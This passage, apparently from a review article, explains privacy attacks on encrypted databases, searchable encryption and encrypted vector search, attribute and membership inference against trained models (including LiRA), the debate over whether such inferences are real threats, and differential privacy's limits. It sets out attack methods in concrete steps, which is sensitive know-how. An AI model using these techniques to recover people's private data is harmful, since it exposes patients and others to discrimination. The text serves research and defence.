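| Disease severity | 100% in 51% | 100% in 100% |
| Length of stay | 83% in 50% | 99.77% in 100% |
| Age | 10% in 84.5% | 99% in 82.5% |
| Type of admission | 60% in 65% | 100% in 78.5% |
| Whether the patient died | 100% in 100% | Not tested |
| Race | 60% in 69.5% | Not tested |
| Main diagnostic category | 40% in 27.5% | Not tested |

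Deterministic encryption concealed most patients' ages because many ages are about equally common, but order-preserving encryption, which also reveals their order, exposed nearly all of them in most hospitals. Diagnoses were much harder to recover than in the clinic example because the column had 25 categories and hospitals treat different mixtures of illness.

Some columns are easy to recover because they have few possible values. More patients survive a hospital stay than die, so in a column that records only survival or death, the rarer ciphertext must mean death. The attack found the patients who died, which a guess that everyone survived could not have done.

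The thief can use public data instead of a restricted survey. With public data from Texas, the deterministic attack did slightly worse on race and diagnosis and about as well on the other attributes tested. Most of the attacks took less than a second per hospital on a laptop, and the slowest, the cumulative attack on length of stay, took 36 seconds.

The attacks recovered the values in columns but did not link rows to named patients. Naveed and colleagues argue that recovering the values already counts as a failure of the encrypted database, because its designers promised to keep every value confidential. To learn about a particular patient, the thief also has to find that patient's row. Age, sex, race and month of admission may be enough to find the row of a neighbour or colleague.

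### Did the researchers misuse these systems?

Some critics of the study objected that it had used the databases in ways their designers never intended. They said an administrator should mark sensitive columns, which CryptDB then keeps under standard encryption, and use order-preserving encryption only for values whose order reveals little. Kamara (2015), in *Attacking Encrypted Database Systems*, replied that the server cannot search or sort a marked column. An organisation that follows the advice can therefore query only data it doesn't consider sensitive, which defeats the purpose of an encrypted database.

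The study chose columns that a medical records system would plausibly need to search. Naveed and colleagues confirmed that OpenEMR, an open-source system, used six of the twelve, including age, race and whether the patient died. For the others, they relied on their own assumptions about what hospitals need.

Kamara also disputed the advice to use order-preserving encryption for unpredictable values. He estimated that if patients' ages were completely random between 0 and 124, a hospital with about 604 patients would probably have someone of every age, and a thief could recover all the ages by sorting the ciphertexts. In the survey, 79% of hospitals had more patients than that. Real ages aren't spread so evenly, so this is an argument about the advice rather than about actual hospitals. The cumulative attack had already shown that real ages are exposed too.

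Marking columns as sensitive protects only data that the server never has to search, such as a doctor's free-text notes. These databases were attractive because they could search encrypted data, and CryptDB's designers had promised to protect applications, not just the columns that applications don't query.

### What does searchable encryption reveal?

Searchable encryption lets a server search documents by keyword without making every repeated value visible in advance. Dimobi (2026), in *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring*, describes the usual method:

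1. The owner makes an index that lists, for each keyword, the documents that contain it.
2. The owner encrypts the index and the documents and uploads both to the server.
3. To search for a keyword, the owner uses a secret key to turn it into a token, a code that looks random to the server.
4. The server looks up the token in the encrypted index and returns the matching documents, which the owner decrypts.

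Each search reveals to the server which encrypted documents match (the access pattern), how many match (the volume pattern) and whether someone has made the same search before (the search pattern). It does not reveal the keyword or the contents of the documents.

Suppose an attacker on the server already has copies of most of a company's emails, perhaps from an earlier breach, and wants to know what its lawyers are searching for. "Merger" is the only word that appears in exactly 37 emails, so when a search returns 37 emails, the attacker can be fairly sure it was for "merger". The next search returns 20 emails, and both "audit" and "budget" appear in 20. The attacker knows that 12 of the emails containing "audit" also contain "merger", but only three of those containing "budget" do. If 12 of the 20 results also came up in the first search, the second search was probably for "audit".

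The first attack of this kind, by Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu in 2012, used information about how often pairs of keywords occur together. It also required the attacker to already know some of the searches. In 2015, Cash, Grubbs and colleagues found that it was too inaccurate to be useful unless the attacker knew most of the documents. This seriously limited the attack, because an attacker who has nearly all the documents has little left to learn except the searches.

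Later attacks have needed less information. *Query Recovery from Easy to Hard* (2024) found that searches for unusually frequent keywords are the easiest to identify, and that attackers can then use these to recover the others. Other attacks use documents similar to the target's, such as another firm's emails, instead of copies of the target's own.

An attacker who can add documents to the database needs even less knowledge. Suppose the attacker wants to distinguish 1,000 keywords and can send the target emails, which the target's software then encrypts and indexes. Ten emails are enough, because each keyword can be included in or left out of each email, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The attacker uses a different combination for each keyword, so the set of these emails that a search returns identifies the keyword. But the attacker must send the emails, watch the server and be able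 to recognise the new emails after encryption. Su, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Leak*, consider such attacks impractical for a server under normal operating constraints, so they studied an attacker who only watches.

Searches that combine several keywords are more common online than searches for one. They can be easier to identify than the number of possible combinations suggests, which is 161,700 for three words chosen from just 100. To save time, many efficient systems first look up the rarest of the three words and then check which of those documents contain the other two. The server can therefore see how many documents contain the rarest word and when two searches have the same rarest word. One attack uses this information to identify that word, rules out words that people seldom search for with it, and chooses among the remaining combinations by looking at the documents returned.

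With 161,700 possible searches, the attack recovered at least one keyword 95% of the time, at least two 83% of the time and all three 58% of the time. The attacker needed a collection of similar documents and data on how often people search for words and pairs of words. Su and colleagues suggest getting the search data from public sources such as Google Trends, or from old search records. A company's internal searches may differ a lot from the public's, and real vocabularies are much larger than 100 words, so the attack may succeed less often on an ordinary archive.

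Dimobi found a simpler leak in a system that encrypted documents but left their file names unchanged. Software monitoring the server could detect which named files each search opened, so an attacker who knew which keywords some of the files contained could infer what was being searched for. The test covered only 100 emails. Random file names would remove this leak, but the server could still detect which files it opened together.

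### Searching for ranges and rows

Database queries often ask for a range, such as all patients with a severity score from 2 to 4. Even if the encryption hides the scores and their order, the server can still see how often each record comes back. On a scale from 1 to 5, there are 15 possible ranges. Nine of them include 3, eight include 2, eight include 4, five include 1, and five include 5. If users choose all the ranges equally often, records with a score of 3 come back in 60% of the queries, and those with a score of 1 or 5 in 33%.

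The server can learn more from which records come back together. Four of the 15 ranges include both 1 and 2, but only two include both 1 and 4, so the server can tell which records lie at the same end of the scale. In this example, it would still need one known record to tell which end is high. *How Query Distribution Knowledge Breaks Multidimensional Encrypted Range Queries, With Guarantees* (2025) extends this approach to queries about several attributes at once. Its attack compares how often groups of records are returned together to how often that should happen for each possible set of values, then uses a solver to search for a database that fits all the comparisons. The attacker must know which ranges users tend to ask for, and more than one database may fit.

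Attackers can also combine evidence from several columns. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on encrypted SQL databases (the common kind that store data in tables), published by Sun and colleagues in 2026, that uses the connections between columns to infer more values step by step. For example, an attacker who has identified the column for sex could use it to recognise diagnoses that occur only in women. Frequency analysis of one column at a time would miss this clue.

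### Encrypted vector search

Attackers can often recover text from the embeddings that search tools use, so some services encrypt the embeddings as well as the documents. A search returns the records whose embeddings are most similar to the embedding of the question. Many of these services still reveal to the server a fixed identifier for each record it returns.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these identifiers reveal what the records are about. In their example, five searches of seven medical records return {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6}. To measure how closely two records are connected, the attacker divides the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned at least one of them. Records 5 and 6 always appear together and score 1, records 1 and 2 score 2/3, and records 4 and 5 score 1/4. The records therefore fall into two groups, 1 to 4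 and 5 to 7, perhaps because one group is about heart disease and the other about skin disease.

The researchers tested two ways of naming the still unnamed groups. In the first, the attacker knows roughly what share of the database belongs to each category and matches these shares to the sizes of the groups. In the second, the attacker knows the categories of 1% of the records, chosen at random, and spreads these labels to closely connected records. The table shows how often each method gave a record the right category after 2,000 searches that each returned 100 records.

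| Collection | Categories | Always guess the largest category | Attacker knows category shares | Attacker knows 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo Answers questions | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% |
| Medical exam questions | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% |
| Small photographs | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% |

The attacker who knew only the category shares did worse than simple guessing on two of the four collections. For the photographs, the groups still contained a lot of information, since the best possible name for each group would have given 34% of the records the right category. But many categories were about the same size, so the attacker couldn't tell which name belonged to which group. Even on news articles, this method's accuracy varied widely between runs.

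An attacker who knew a few labels could solve most of this problem. The attacker could also infer the subject of a search from the records it returned, and was right 87% of the time on news articles. Much simpler methods did nearly as well with the same labels. One gave each news article the label of the known record most closely connected to it, and was right 80% of the time. The attack's success therefore depends more on the leak than on its complex calculations.

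Encrypting the embeddings in Quiver, a real system, barely affected the attacker who knew 1% of the labels. The attacker's accuracy on news articles fell from 84.3% to 84.2%, even though the encryption made the search itself less accurate. The attack infers a document's category but doesn't recover any text. In a clinic's database, that category might be the diagnosis, although none of the collections tested contained patient records.

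### A stolen copy or a watched server?

The thief in the hospital study needed only one copy of the database. Naveed and colleagues chose this weak attacker because organisations worry about stolen data and dishonest administrators. If deterministic encryption fails against someone who steals a single backup, it will also fail against someone who can watch the queries.

The attacks on searchable encryption and vector search usually require an attacker to watch the server for some time, as the cloud provider or an undetected intruder could. A thief who takes only the encrypted index, before anyone has used it, learns little beyond its size. Searchable encryption is therefore an improvement on deterministic encryption for an organisation mainly worried about stolen backups. But a copy taken from a running server may include logs or memory that record past searches, from which the thief could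 learn some of what they would have learned by watching the server.

An attacker does not need to watch for long. In the vector search tests, the attacker who knew 1% of the labels was right about 80% of the news articles returned by 100 searches, and about 85% after 4,000. On the photographs, accuracy rose more, from 18% to 28%. *Peekaboo, I See Your Queries* (2025) presents attacks for an observer who sees the server only intermittently, on systems that let owners add and delete documents.

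The prior knowledge an attacker needs is often harder to judge. To use the 1% of known labels, the attacker must know which identifier on the server belongs to which known record. This is easy if a database of scientific papers keeps their public identifiers, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but a hospital's internal numbers would be harder to link to known patients. Category shares are easier to find because health agencies publish statistics on diagnoses, but they were much less useful to the attacker.

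### Hiding the pattern

The least demanding defence is to hide part of the pattern. With padding, the server returns dummy documents along with the real ones so that different searches appear to have the same number of results. For example, every search with 33 to 64 matches could return exactly 64 documents. A search for "merger" with 37 matches would then look the same size as the others in that range, but the owner would have to download 27 useless documents. More padding gives better protection but increases the amount to download. Su and colleagues report that their attack remained effective against two published defences, one that pads the results and one that obscures which documents match.

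Another approach, used by a system called Pancake, is to make all records look equally popular by adding false requests for the ones people seldom need. *Aspire* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack can get around this when one search tends to lead to another. If people who look up a disease usually look up its treatment next, the order of the requests still carries information even when every record is requested equally often.

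Some designers have added noise to the access pattern and claimed that the result satisfies differential privacy. *Sprinkle Differential Privacy on a Bit of Everything* (2026), a conference talk, examined two such schemes for searchable encryption and concluded that differential privacy's guarantees can fail to match what a system needs to protect. For example, a guarantee about one small change in the data or the searches may do little to hide a pattern that builds up over many searches.

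Oblivious access aims to hide the whole access pattern. One method, oblivious RAM, re-encrypts each record and moves it to a new random place after every use. If the owner reads the same record twice, the server sees two requests for apparently unrelated places. The extra data the owner must transfer per request grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of records, so the minimum overhead roughly doubles between 1,000 records and a million. Another method, private information retrieval, lets the owner fetch a record without revealing which one. The server must usually process every record for each request, because it could infer that the owner didn't want any record it skipped.

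In 2015, Naveed and colleagues considered oblivious RAM and fully homomorphic encryption, the kind that allows any calculation, too slow for practical databases. Researchers have since made both more efficient. *FHE-SQL* (2025) proposes a database that uses fully homomorphic encryption to hide which stored values are equal or larger than others. Aspire, designed by Nie and colleagues, handles many searches together. It spreads the records over many small groups and makes one hidden request to each group, so the server doesn't have to go through the whole database separately for every search.

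On a database of about 4.2 million entries, Aspire answered 5,461 keyword searches in 7.53 seconds and transferred 16.1 megabytes. That averages 1.38 milliseconds and about 3 kilobytes per search, but only if the owner makes thousands of searches at once. Aspire therefore suits an organisation that can collect its searches, such as a company that checks a long list of customers overnight, better than a doctor who needs to look up one patient immediately. The owner's computer also has to store about 5.6 megabytes and keep recent changes until it sends them to the server.

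Aspire still reveals the size of the database and the time, number and type of operations. To hide these, the owner would have to send requests at a constant rate, most of them dummy requests, and reserve a fixed amount of space from the start. Nie and colleagues decided against this because of the overhead, and because no published leakage-abuse attack relies on such information alone. They accept that timing can help someone who knows a lot about the user. For example, a server operator who knows that a customer usually looks up certain restaurants at lunchtime can guess what a search at noon is about, even if the system hides the records it returns.

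## How much of what an attack recovers is leaked, and how much is guessed?

A server operator who guesses that a search at noon is for a restaurant will often be right, even without watching the server. Many inference attacks succeed partly through guesses like this. Researchers disagree about how much such guesses contribute, and about whether a correct guess violates anyone's privacy.

### Does a study of smoking violate a smoker's privacy?

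Suppose a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that already knows Anna smokes infers that she has a higher risk of cancer and raises her premium. It would have done the same even if Anna had never taken part in the study.

*Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain the reasoning behind differential privacy, which limits only the effect of a person's own record. Anna's premium goes up whether or not she takes part in the study, so taking part does her no harm. It would harm her if the insurer used the study's data to find out that she smokes, because that fact would come from her own record. Many privacy researchers have stopped counting attribute inference as a violation because of what the paper describes as a near-paradox, in which a model seems to violate the privacy of someone whose data it never used.

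Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, criticised inference attacks in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* (Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang, 2022) lists the post after the warfarin study, as a response to such attacks. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) summarises his argument as a claim that statistical inference is just "science". On this view, the link between a gene and a warfarin dose is a fact about warfarin, and a patient whose genotype an attacker infers from that link has no more reason than Anna to complain about the researchers.

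Jayaraman and Evans only partly accept this. They point out that someone harmed by an inference doesn't care whether it came from their own record or from a general pattern. They add that the argument works only if the attacker already knows the pattern. Everyone knows that smoking causes cancer, but a company may have trained a model on customers about whom nobody else has statistics. If it releases the model, outsiders can learn patterns they could not have found themselves and apply them to individuals. Graham Cormode had argued in 2011 that this should count as a privacy risk even for people outside the training data.

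Part of the disagreement comes from comparing an attack with different baselines.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The attack and a guess of the most common answer | Everything the attacker gained from the model and from knowing other facts about the person |
| An attacker with the model and one without it | What the release of the model added |
| People in the training data and people outside it | What taking part added |

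A patient deciding whether to join the warfarin study would need to know the three-point gap between training patients and others, but one worried about an insurer may care more about the attack's 22-point gain over the simplest guess.

### Guessing without the model

Imputation means filling in a missing value from the values that are present. Survey researchers have used it since the 1970s to deal with unanswered questions and have not traditionally considered it a privacy issue. If *v* is everything known about a person, imputation chooses the value *t* with the highest probability *P*(*t* | *v*), which it estimates from similar people's records. An attribute inference attack has the same goal, but the attacker can also use a model trained on the target's record.

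Jayaraman and Evans therefore gave the same auxiliary data to attackers with access to the model and attackers without it. When they tried to infer race in US census data, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, and imputation was right 82% of the time. Two existing black-box attacks that relied on the model's confidence were right only 6% of the time, because they did not factor in how common each race was. An attack that combined the model's confidence with imputation reached 83%, so nearly all of its success came from imputation.

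They then set a task closer to what a real attacker might want. The attacker had to pick, from 10,000 people in the training data, the 100 most likely to belong to a minority group. One model predicted surgical procedures for patients at Texas hospitals, about 28% of whom were Hispanic. The other predicted which Americans earned more than $90,000, and about 6% of the people in its data were Asian.

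Jayaraman and Evans also designed a white-box attack that uses the model's neurons, the units that carry out its calculations. The attacker takes records of people whose ethnicity is known, sets the ethnicity to "Hispanic" in all of them, and runs them through the model. The attacker then finds the ten neurons whose activity best separates the people who really are Hispanic from the rest, and measures their activity for each target.

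The table shows what share of the 100 chosen people belonged to the group. Both attacks in the last two columns also used imputation.

| Data | Similar records the attacker has | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| Hospital | 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| Hospital | 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| Census | 5,000 | 91% | 89% | 87% |
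| Census | 500 | 25% | 27% | 85% |
| Census | 50 | 55% | 60% | 73% |

An attacker with 5,000 similar records gained nothing measurable from the model. Black-box access helped a little when the attacker had fewer records, but most of these gains were within the margin of error. White-box access helped a lot. With 50 hospital records, imputation did slightly worse than picking patients at random, while the white-box attack was right about half the time.

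The gain may be somewhat exaggerated. On the census data, imputation did much better with 50 records than with 500, which suggests that the method was unstable when it had little data. A better way of guessing from small samples might have reduced the gain.

Most of what the white-box attacker learned was about the population. Jayaraman and Evans removed the records of about 39 Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack had found and imputation had missed, then retrained the model. The attack still found about 23 of them. They also trained a hospital model with differential privacy, and the white-box attack without imputation was right 49% of the time about patients in the training data and 48% about others. Yet for an attacker with only 50 similar records, access to this model raised accuracy by 22 points over imputation. Releasing the model greatly increased patients' exposure, and it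 made almost no difference whether their records were in the training data. Patients could not have avoided this by withholding their records, so only the model's owner could have prevented it.

### A fairer baseline

If 98% of construction workers are men, anyone can infer a construction worker's sex with 98% accuracy by always guessing "male". An attack that achieves the same accuracy is therefore not evidence of a leak. Francis and Wagner use this example to show that a weak baseline, such as 50% accuracy, can make harmless data look dangerous.

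Their 2025 method removes the target's record from the original data and trains the best available predictor on everyone else's. This predictor's inferences about the target don't depend on the target's record, so the method counts an attack as a leak only if it outperforms the predictor. This baseline is deliberately demanding, because no real attacker would have everyone else's data. The comparison measures how much including the target's record adds to what an attacker can infer. The method would not count the advantage that Jayaraman and Evans found for an attacker with 50 records, because that attacker learned only what everyone else's records would have shown.

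The baseline can also hide a leak if other records contain the target's information. Two people with a joint bank account may have nearly identical records, so removing one record leaves most of its information in the data. Francis and Wagner recommend removing such linked records too, or using a predictor that is less sensitive to them.

Their other change concerns attacks that make a guess only when they are confident. Most earlier measures averaged accuracy over all the targets, which can hide a small group of people about whom the attacker is almost always right. Francis and Wagner instead score each attack at several confidence cut-offs, using both its precision and the share of people it makes a guess about. They then compare the best score with the baseline's best score:

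loss of anonymity = (attack − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If the baseline scores 0.10 and the attack 0.30, the loss is 0.22. If the baseline scores 0.75 and the attack 0.95, the loss is 0.80. Both attacks gain 20 points, but the second removes most of the doubt the baseline left.

They tried 8,883 attacks on tables in which they had randomly swapped 20% of the values. The older approach gave the wrong result for more than a quarter of the attacks, nearly always by rating the data safe when the new measure showed a risk. A stricter baseline therefore doesn't always make attacks look less serious. When they swapped 80% of the values, both approaches rated the data safe.

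The new score still gives little weight to very small groups. With a baseline of 10%, Francis and Wagner would consider data strongly anonymous even if an attack could make a guess about one person in a thousand and be right 92% of the time. They reason that few attackers would bother with an attack that so rarely produces a guess. But in a database of a million people, that attack would expose about 920 of them, and an attacker with a list of everyone's names could run it on the whole list.

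### Testing for leaks about particular people

Membership inference is a more direct test of whether a model reveals something about the people in its training data. Researchers usually set it up as a game. They train a model, then toss a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or one from the same population that wasn't used in training. The attacker queries the model and guesses which kind of record it is. Knowing what is typical of the population doesn't help, because both kinds of record come from it. Any success beyond chance must therefore come from the effect of the training records on the model.

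Models are usually more confident about records they were trained on, and the simplest attack relies on this. The attacker calculates the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the model's confidence in the correct answer. The loss falls as confidence rises, so the attacker infers that a record was in the training data if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

This produces many false positives, because some records are easy for any model. A textbook case of pneumonia may get 99% confidence from a model that has never seen that X-ray. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how later attacks correct for this. One of the strongest is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022:

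1. Train many imitation models, called shadow models, on data like the target model's. Include the record in the training data for some and leave it out for others.
2. Convert each model's confidence in the correct answer to a score, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and fit a bell curve to the scores of each group.
3. Calculate the target model's score and compare how likely it is under the two curves.

Suppose the models trained with the record have an average score of 4 (about 98% confidence), those trained without it have an average of 2 (about 88%), and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4 from the target model is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if the record was in its training data as if it was not.

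Researchers usually scored an attack by how often it won the game, but this can hide a serious leak. An attack that identified 1% of members with certainty and guessed about everyone else would win only about 50.25% of the time. Researchers therefore now prefer to report the true positive rate (the share of members that the attack finds) at a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), often 0.1%.

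### How often is a positive result right?

The coin toss makes half of the records members, but in practice most of the people an attacker might ask about were probably not in the training data. If *p* now stands for the share who were, the formula for matching forum accounts becomes

precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

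Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, one in ten of whom is a member, using an attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack correctly flags 50 of the 1,000 members and wrongly flags nine of the 9,000 non-members, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is about 85%. If only one in a hundred is a member, the attack correctly flags five people and wrongly flags about ten, and its precision falls to about 34%.

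The table applies the formula to this example and to rates that Jebreel and colleagues collected from published experiments. The 2017 attack, by Shokri and colleagues, was the first well-known one on neural networks.

| Attack | TPR | FPR | Precision, 1 in 2 are members | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 85% | 34% |
| 2017 attack, hospital records | 86% | 38.6% | 69% | 20% | 2% |
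| LiRA, hospital records | 33.2% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% | 77% |
| LiRA, small photographs | 2.2% | 0.001% | 99.95% | 99.6% | 96% |

The 2017 attack finds most of the members, but its low precision would make it nearly useless for searching a large population. LiRA finds fewer members, but most of the people it flags are members even when members are rare, so membership inference can be more precise than the early attacks were.

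### The sceptics' case

Domingo-Ferrer argues that even an accurate membership test would rarely reveal anything private. Suppose Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a model's training data. She knows his age, job and postcode, and she learns from the attack that a record with these details was in the data. The record may belong to someone else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. Alice could be sure only if the data covered the whole population, but then she would already know that Neil was in it.

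If several records match what she knows about Neil but show different incomes, she can't tell which income is his. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that an attack can support an unequivocal inference only if the data is exhaustive and everyone who matches the target has a similar value for the sensitive attribute. Few training sets meet both requirements, and a developer can ensure theirs doesn't by training on a sample.

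Jebreel and colleagues turned this argument into five conditions that must all hold before they consider membership inference a real threat to a predictive model:

- Disclosure. The training data meets Domingo-Ferrer's two requirements, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible.
- No overfitting. The model's accuracy is at most ten percentage points higher on its training data than on new data. Overfitted models, which have learned their training examples too closely, are easy to attack but work poorly in practice.
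- Competitiveness. The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best published result for the task.
- Reliability. The attack flags almost no non-members, and at least 95% of the people it flags are members when one candidate in ten is.
- Cost. The attack doesn't require excessive computing, such as training two or more extra models.

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 influential attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. None of the datasets covered a whole population. Only 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information passed the test for overfitting, and only 12 of 50 used a competitive model. Sixteen of the 61 were reliable, and eight of the 13 attacks required too much computation. Even setting aside population coverage, no combination met the other four conditions together. They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that developers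 who defend against it may be giving up accuracy unnecessarily.

They also give reasons to doubt the strongest results. LiRA uses between 32 and 256 shadow models, and another team found that it did little better than chance with two. LiRA also needs data that closely resembles the private training data. If a developer trains the same model again from a different random starting point, an attack may flag different people. These problems make it hard to trust a positive result about any one person.

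But an attack that fails to meet the conditions in a published experiment may still work in practice. Two of the conditions concern the model that the researchers chose to attack. If nobody has tried an attack on a competitive model that isn't overfitted, its success there is unknown. Jebreel and colleagues could not assess overfitting for 24 of the 61 combinations. Their standard for competitiveness is also odd for some data. For the hospital records, the best published result they used was 57% accuracy, which came from the 2017 attack paper itself. A clinic may well use a model that misses the standard because it is more than 5% less accurate than the best published one.

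The cost condition excludes some attacks that need little computation. One attack on a model that recognises handwritten digits met every condition except disclosure and cost. It needed 50 extra models, but such small models don't take long to train on an ordinary computer. A better reason not to worry about that attack is that it identified only one member.

### Must a disclosure be certain to do harm?

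The sceptics' disclosure condition assumes that an inference is a threat only if it is unequivocal. Jebreel and colleagues also give a less demanding standard, that an attack should significantly change what the attacker believes. An attack can meet this standard without coming close to certainty. In the example above, a positive result multiplies the odds that someone is a member by TPR / FPR, which is 50, and so raises the probability from 1% to 34%. If the data came from an addiction clinic, an employer might reject a job applicant on that evidence, and being able to deny it would be little help to the applicant if the employer never gave the reason. About two-thirds of the people flagged would be wrongly suspected.

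Jebreel and colleagues accept that uncertain results may provide leads for further investigation, and for some harms a lead is enough. In *Research highlights*, a blog post about attacks on published statistics, Damien Desfontaines describes work by Steed, Qing and Wu on finding households that break occupancy rules in subsidised housing. A landlord who suspected that a family had too many people in a flat could visit to check, and might then evict them. Desfontaines also describes a study by Keyes and Flaxman, which shows how someone could identify transgender young people by reconstructing records from successive surveys and looking for changes in recorded gender.

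Attackers can also sometimes tell which of their inferences are right. Domingo-Ferrer objects that someone who reconstructs a record usually has no original to compare it with. Desfontaines replies that an attacker can run a reconstruction many times, and that the records that keep appearing are more likely to be correct. Domingo-Ferrer and two colleagues argued in 2023 that ranking records this way fails to capture privacy risks. *Generate-then-Verify*, a method by Liu and colleagues, gives stronger evidence. Like the first step of DeSIA, it looks for claims that are true in every database that could be the real one, such as that exactly one person in a census block is 70.

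These replies concern published statistics, where each total is an exact or nearly exact constraint on the data. A trained model's predictions don't usually give an attacker such constraints. The replies therefore refute the claim that inferences from aggregate data are always deniable, but they don't show that attacks on trained models can reach the same certainty.

### Outliers, single-disease datasets and memorised text

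Neil can deny that a record is his only if other people share the details Alice knows. This is a good defence if she knows his age and job, but a poor one if she has his genome or a photograph of him. Membership inference experiments usually give the attacker the whole record, which is less likely to match anyone else the more detailed it is. This makes the test less realistic in another way, because Alice already knows most of what the record could tell her and can learn only that Neil was in the data.

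If a model's training data came only from people with HIV, anyone who learns that Neil was in it also learns his diagnosis, even if the records have no column for it. Jordon and colleagues make the same point about a dataset of smokers, and contrast it with a national census, where being in the data reveals almost nothing. Domingo-Ferrer accepts this exception, as do Jebreel and colleagues. The exception matters because medical researchers often build models for patients with one disease. The data doesn't have to include everyone with HIV to reveal Neil's diagnosis, so the requirement that it cover a whole population is too strict here.

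Outliers are another difficult case for the sceptics. An unusual record tends to affect a model more than a typical record does, so attackers can detect it more easily. Domingo-Ferrer says that tests using outliers make privacy look worse than it is, which is true if the aim is to estimate the average person's risk. But he also says that unusual combinations of attributes are more sensitive and more interesting to an attacker. Jordon and colleagues give the example of wealth data that includes a multi-billionaire, where artificial data based on the real records must either misrepresent the very rich or risk exposing that person. The average risk can therefore be low while the risk to someone with an unusual record, such as a patient with a rare disease, is high.

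The sceptics' argument is weakest for models that generate text, because an attacker may be able to retrieve exact details from them, as Desfontaines notes in another post, *Paper highlight*. If a model outputs a person's name and phone number, an attacker can check the number by calling it, without testing whether any record was in the training data. Jebreel and colleagues limit their conclusions to predictive models and acknowledge that generative models have memorised and leaked training data.

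Avoiding overfitting may not solve this problem. Domingo-Ferrer quotes a 2019 study by Carlini and colleagues, which found that memorisation begins early in training and that common methods of preventing overfitting were not enough to stop it. The study measured memorisation by hiding random sequences in the training text and trying to recover them. Domingo-Ferrer objects that random sequences are outliers and therefore unusually easy to detect. He also cites his own work with colleagues, in which the same methods, with well-chosen settings, balanced privacy and accuracy better than differential privacy did. But that work measured how well an attack could detect membership, whereas Carlini and colleagues tried to recover the hidden text. A real phone number or password can be as unpredictable as a random sequence, so their test is a reasonable model of the secrets people most want to protect.

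The risk also depends on the stage at which text is used to train a language model. Domingo-Ferrer cites research showing that membership inference is barely better than guessing for the huge text collections used in initial training. It works far better on text used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller collection to adapt the model to a particular task. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own emails or patient notes is therefore using private text at the stage where attackers can detect it most easily.

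## Which protections limit inference, and what do they cost?

A developer who fine-tunes a model on patient notes can use differential privacy to set a mathematical limit in advance on how much any one patient's notes affect the result. Differential privacy applies to the procedure that produces an output, such as a hospital total or a trained model. The procedure must include some randomness, so the same data can give different outputs.

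### How far can an output change an attacker's mind?

Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft they wrote for NIST, explain the guarantee by imagining two worlds. In one, a person lives in a city, owns a smartphone and pays by card. In the other, the same person lives off the grid in a cabin, and nobody knows that they exist. Any output should be about equally likely in both worlds. Formally, a procedure *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

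Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*].

Here exp(ε) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε (epsilon). If ε is 0, nobody's data affects the output, so the output is useless. A larger ε allows each person's data to affect the output more.

The same factor limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's records and gives a 10% chance to some fact in the target's record, such as a diagnosis. The odds are 1 to 9. When the attacker sees an output, the rules of probability say that

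new odds = old odds × Pr[output if the fact is true] / Pr[output if the fact is false].

The two cases differ only in the target's record, so the ratio can't be larger than exp(ε). At ε = 1, odds of 1 to 9 can rise to at most 2.718 to 9, a probability of about 23%.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 10% chance can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
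| 2 | 7.4 times | 45% |
| 5 | 148 times | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.96% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker will often learn much less. But at ε = 5, the guarantee alone no longer prevents an attacker from becoming nearly certain.

Membership inference has the same limit, because an attack's true positive rate cannot exceed exp(ε) times its false positive rate. On hospital records, LiRA's true positive rate was 332 times its false positive rate of 0.1%. No attack could reach that ratio with ε below about 5.8. At ε = 1, an attack with the same false positive rate could find at most 0.27% of the members.

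### Hiding one person's sick days

People had suggested adding random noise to statistics long before differential privacy, which provides a rule for how much to add. One common choice is Laplace noise, in which an error of size *z* has a probability density of

(1 / 2*b*) × exp(−|*z*| / *b*),

where *b* is the average size of the error. Suppose the hospital counts at most 30 sick days for each employee. One person can then change any total by at most 30, which changes the probability of any noisy answer by a factor of at most exp(30 / *b*). If the hospital sets *b* to 30 / ε, that factor is exp(ε), as the definition requires.

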